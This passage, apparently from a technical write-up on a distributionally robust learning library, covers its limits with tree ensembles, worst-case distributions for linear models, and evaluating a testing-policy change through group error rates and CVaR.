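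Tree ensembles, which did best in the tabular study, are available only with joint sets. The library trains them approximately, whereas it solves the problem exactly for linear models. A developer who wants to let only P(X) or P(Y | X) change has to give up tree ensembles, and may lose more accuracy than the narrower set gains.

The library can also generate the worst-case distribution for a trained linear model with a Wasserstein or f-divergence set. An analyst can then check whether that distribution resembles any population the model might be used on, as Namkoong did with the US states. For a change in testing policy, the analyst has to write the evaluation separately. If the data record whether each patient had the disease and whether a test was ordered, the evaluation needs only the error rate in each of the four resulting groups and the CVaR among the sick and among the healthy.
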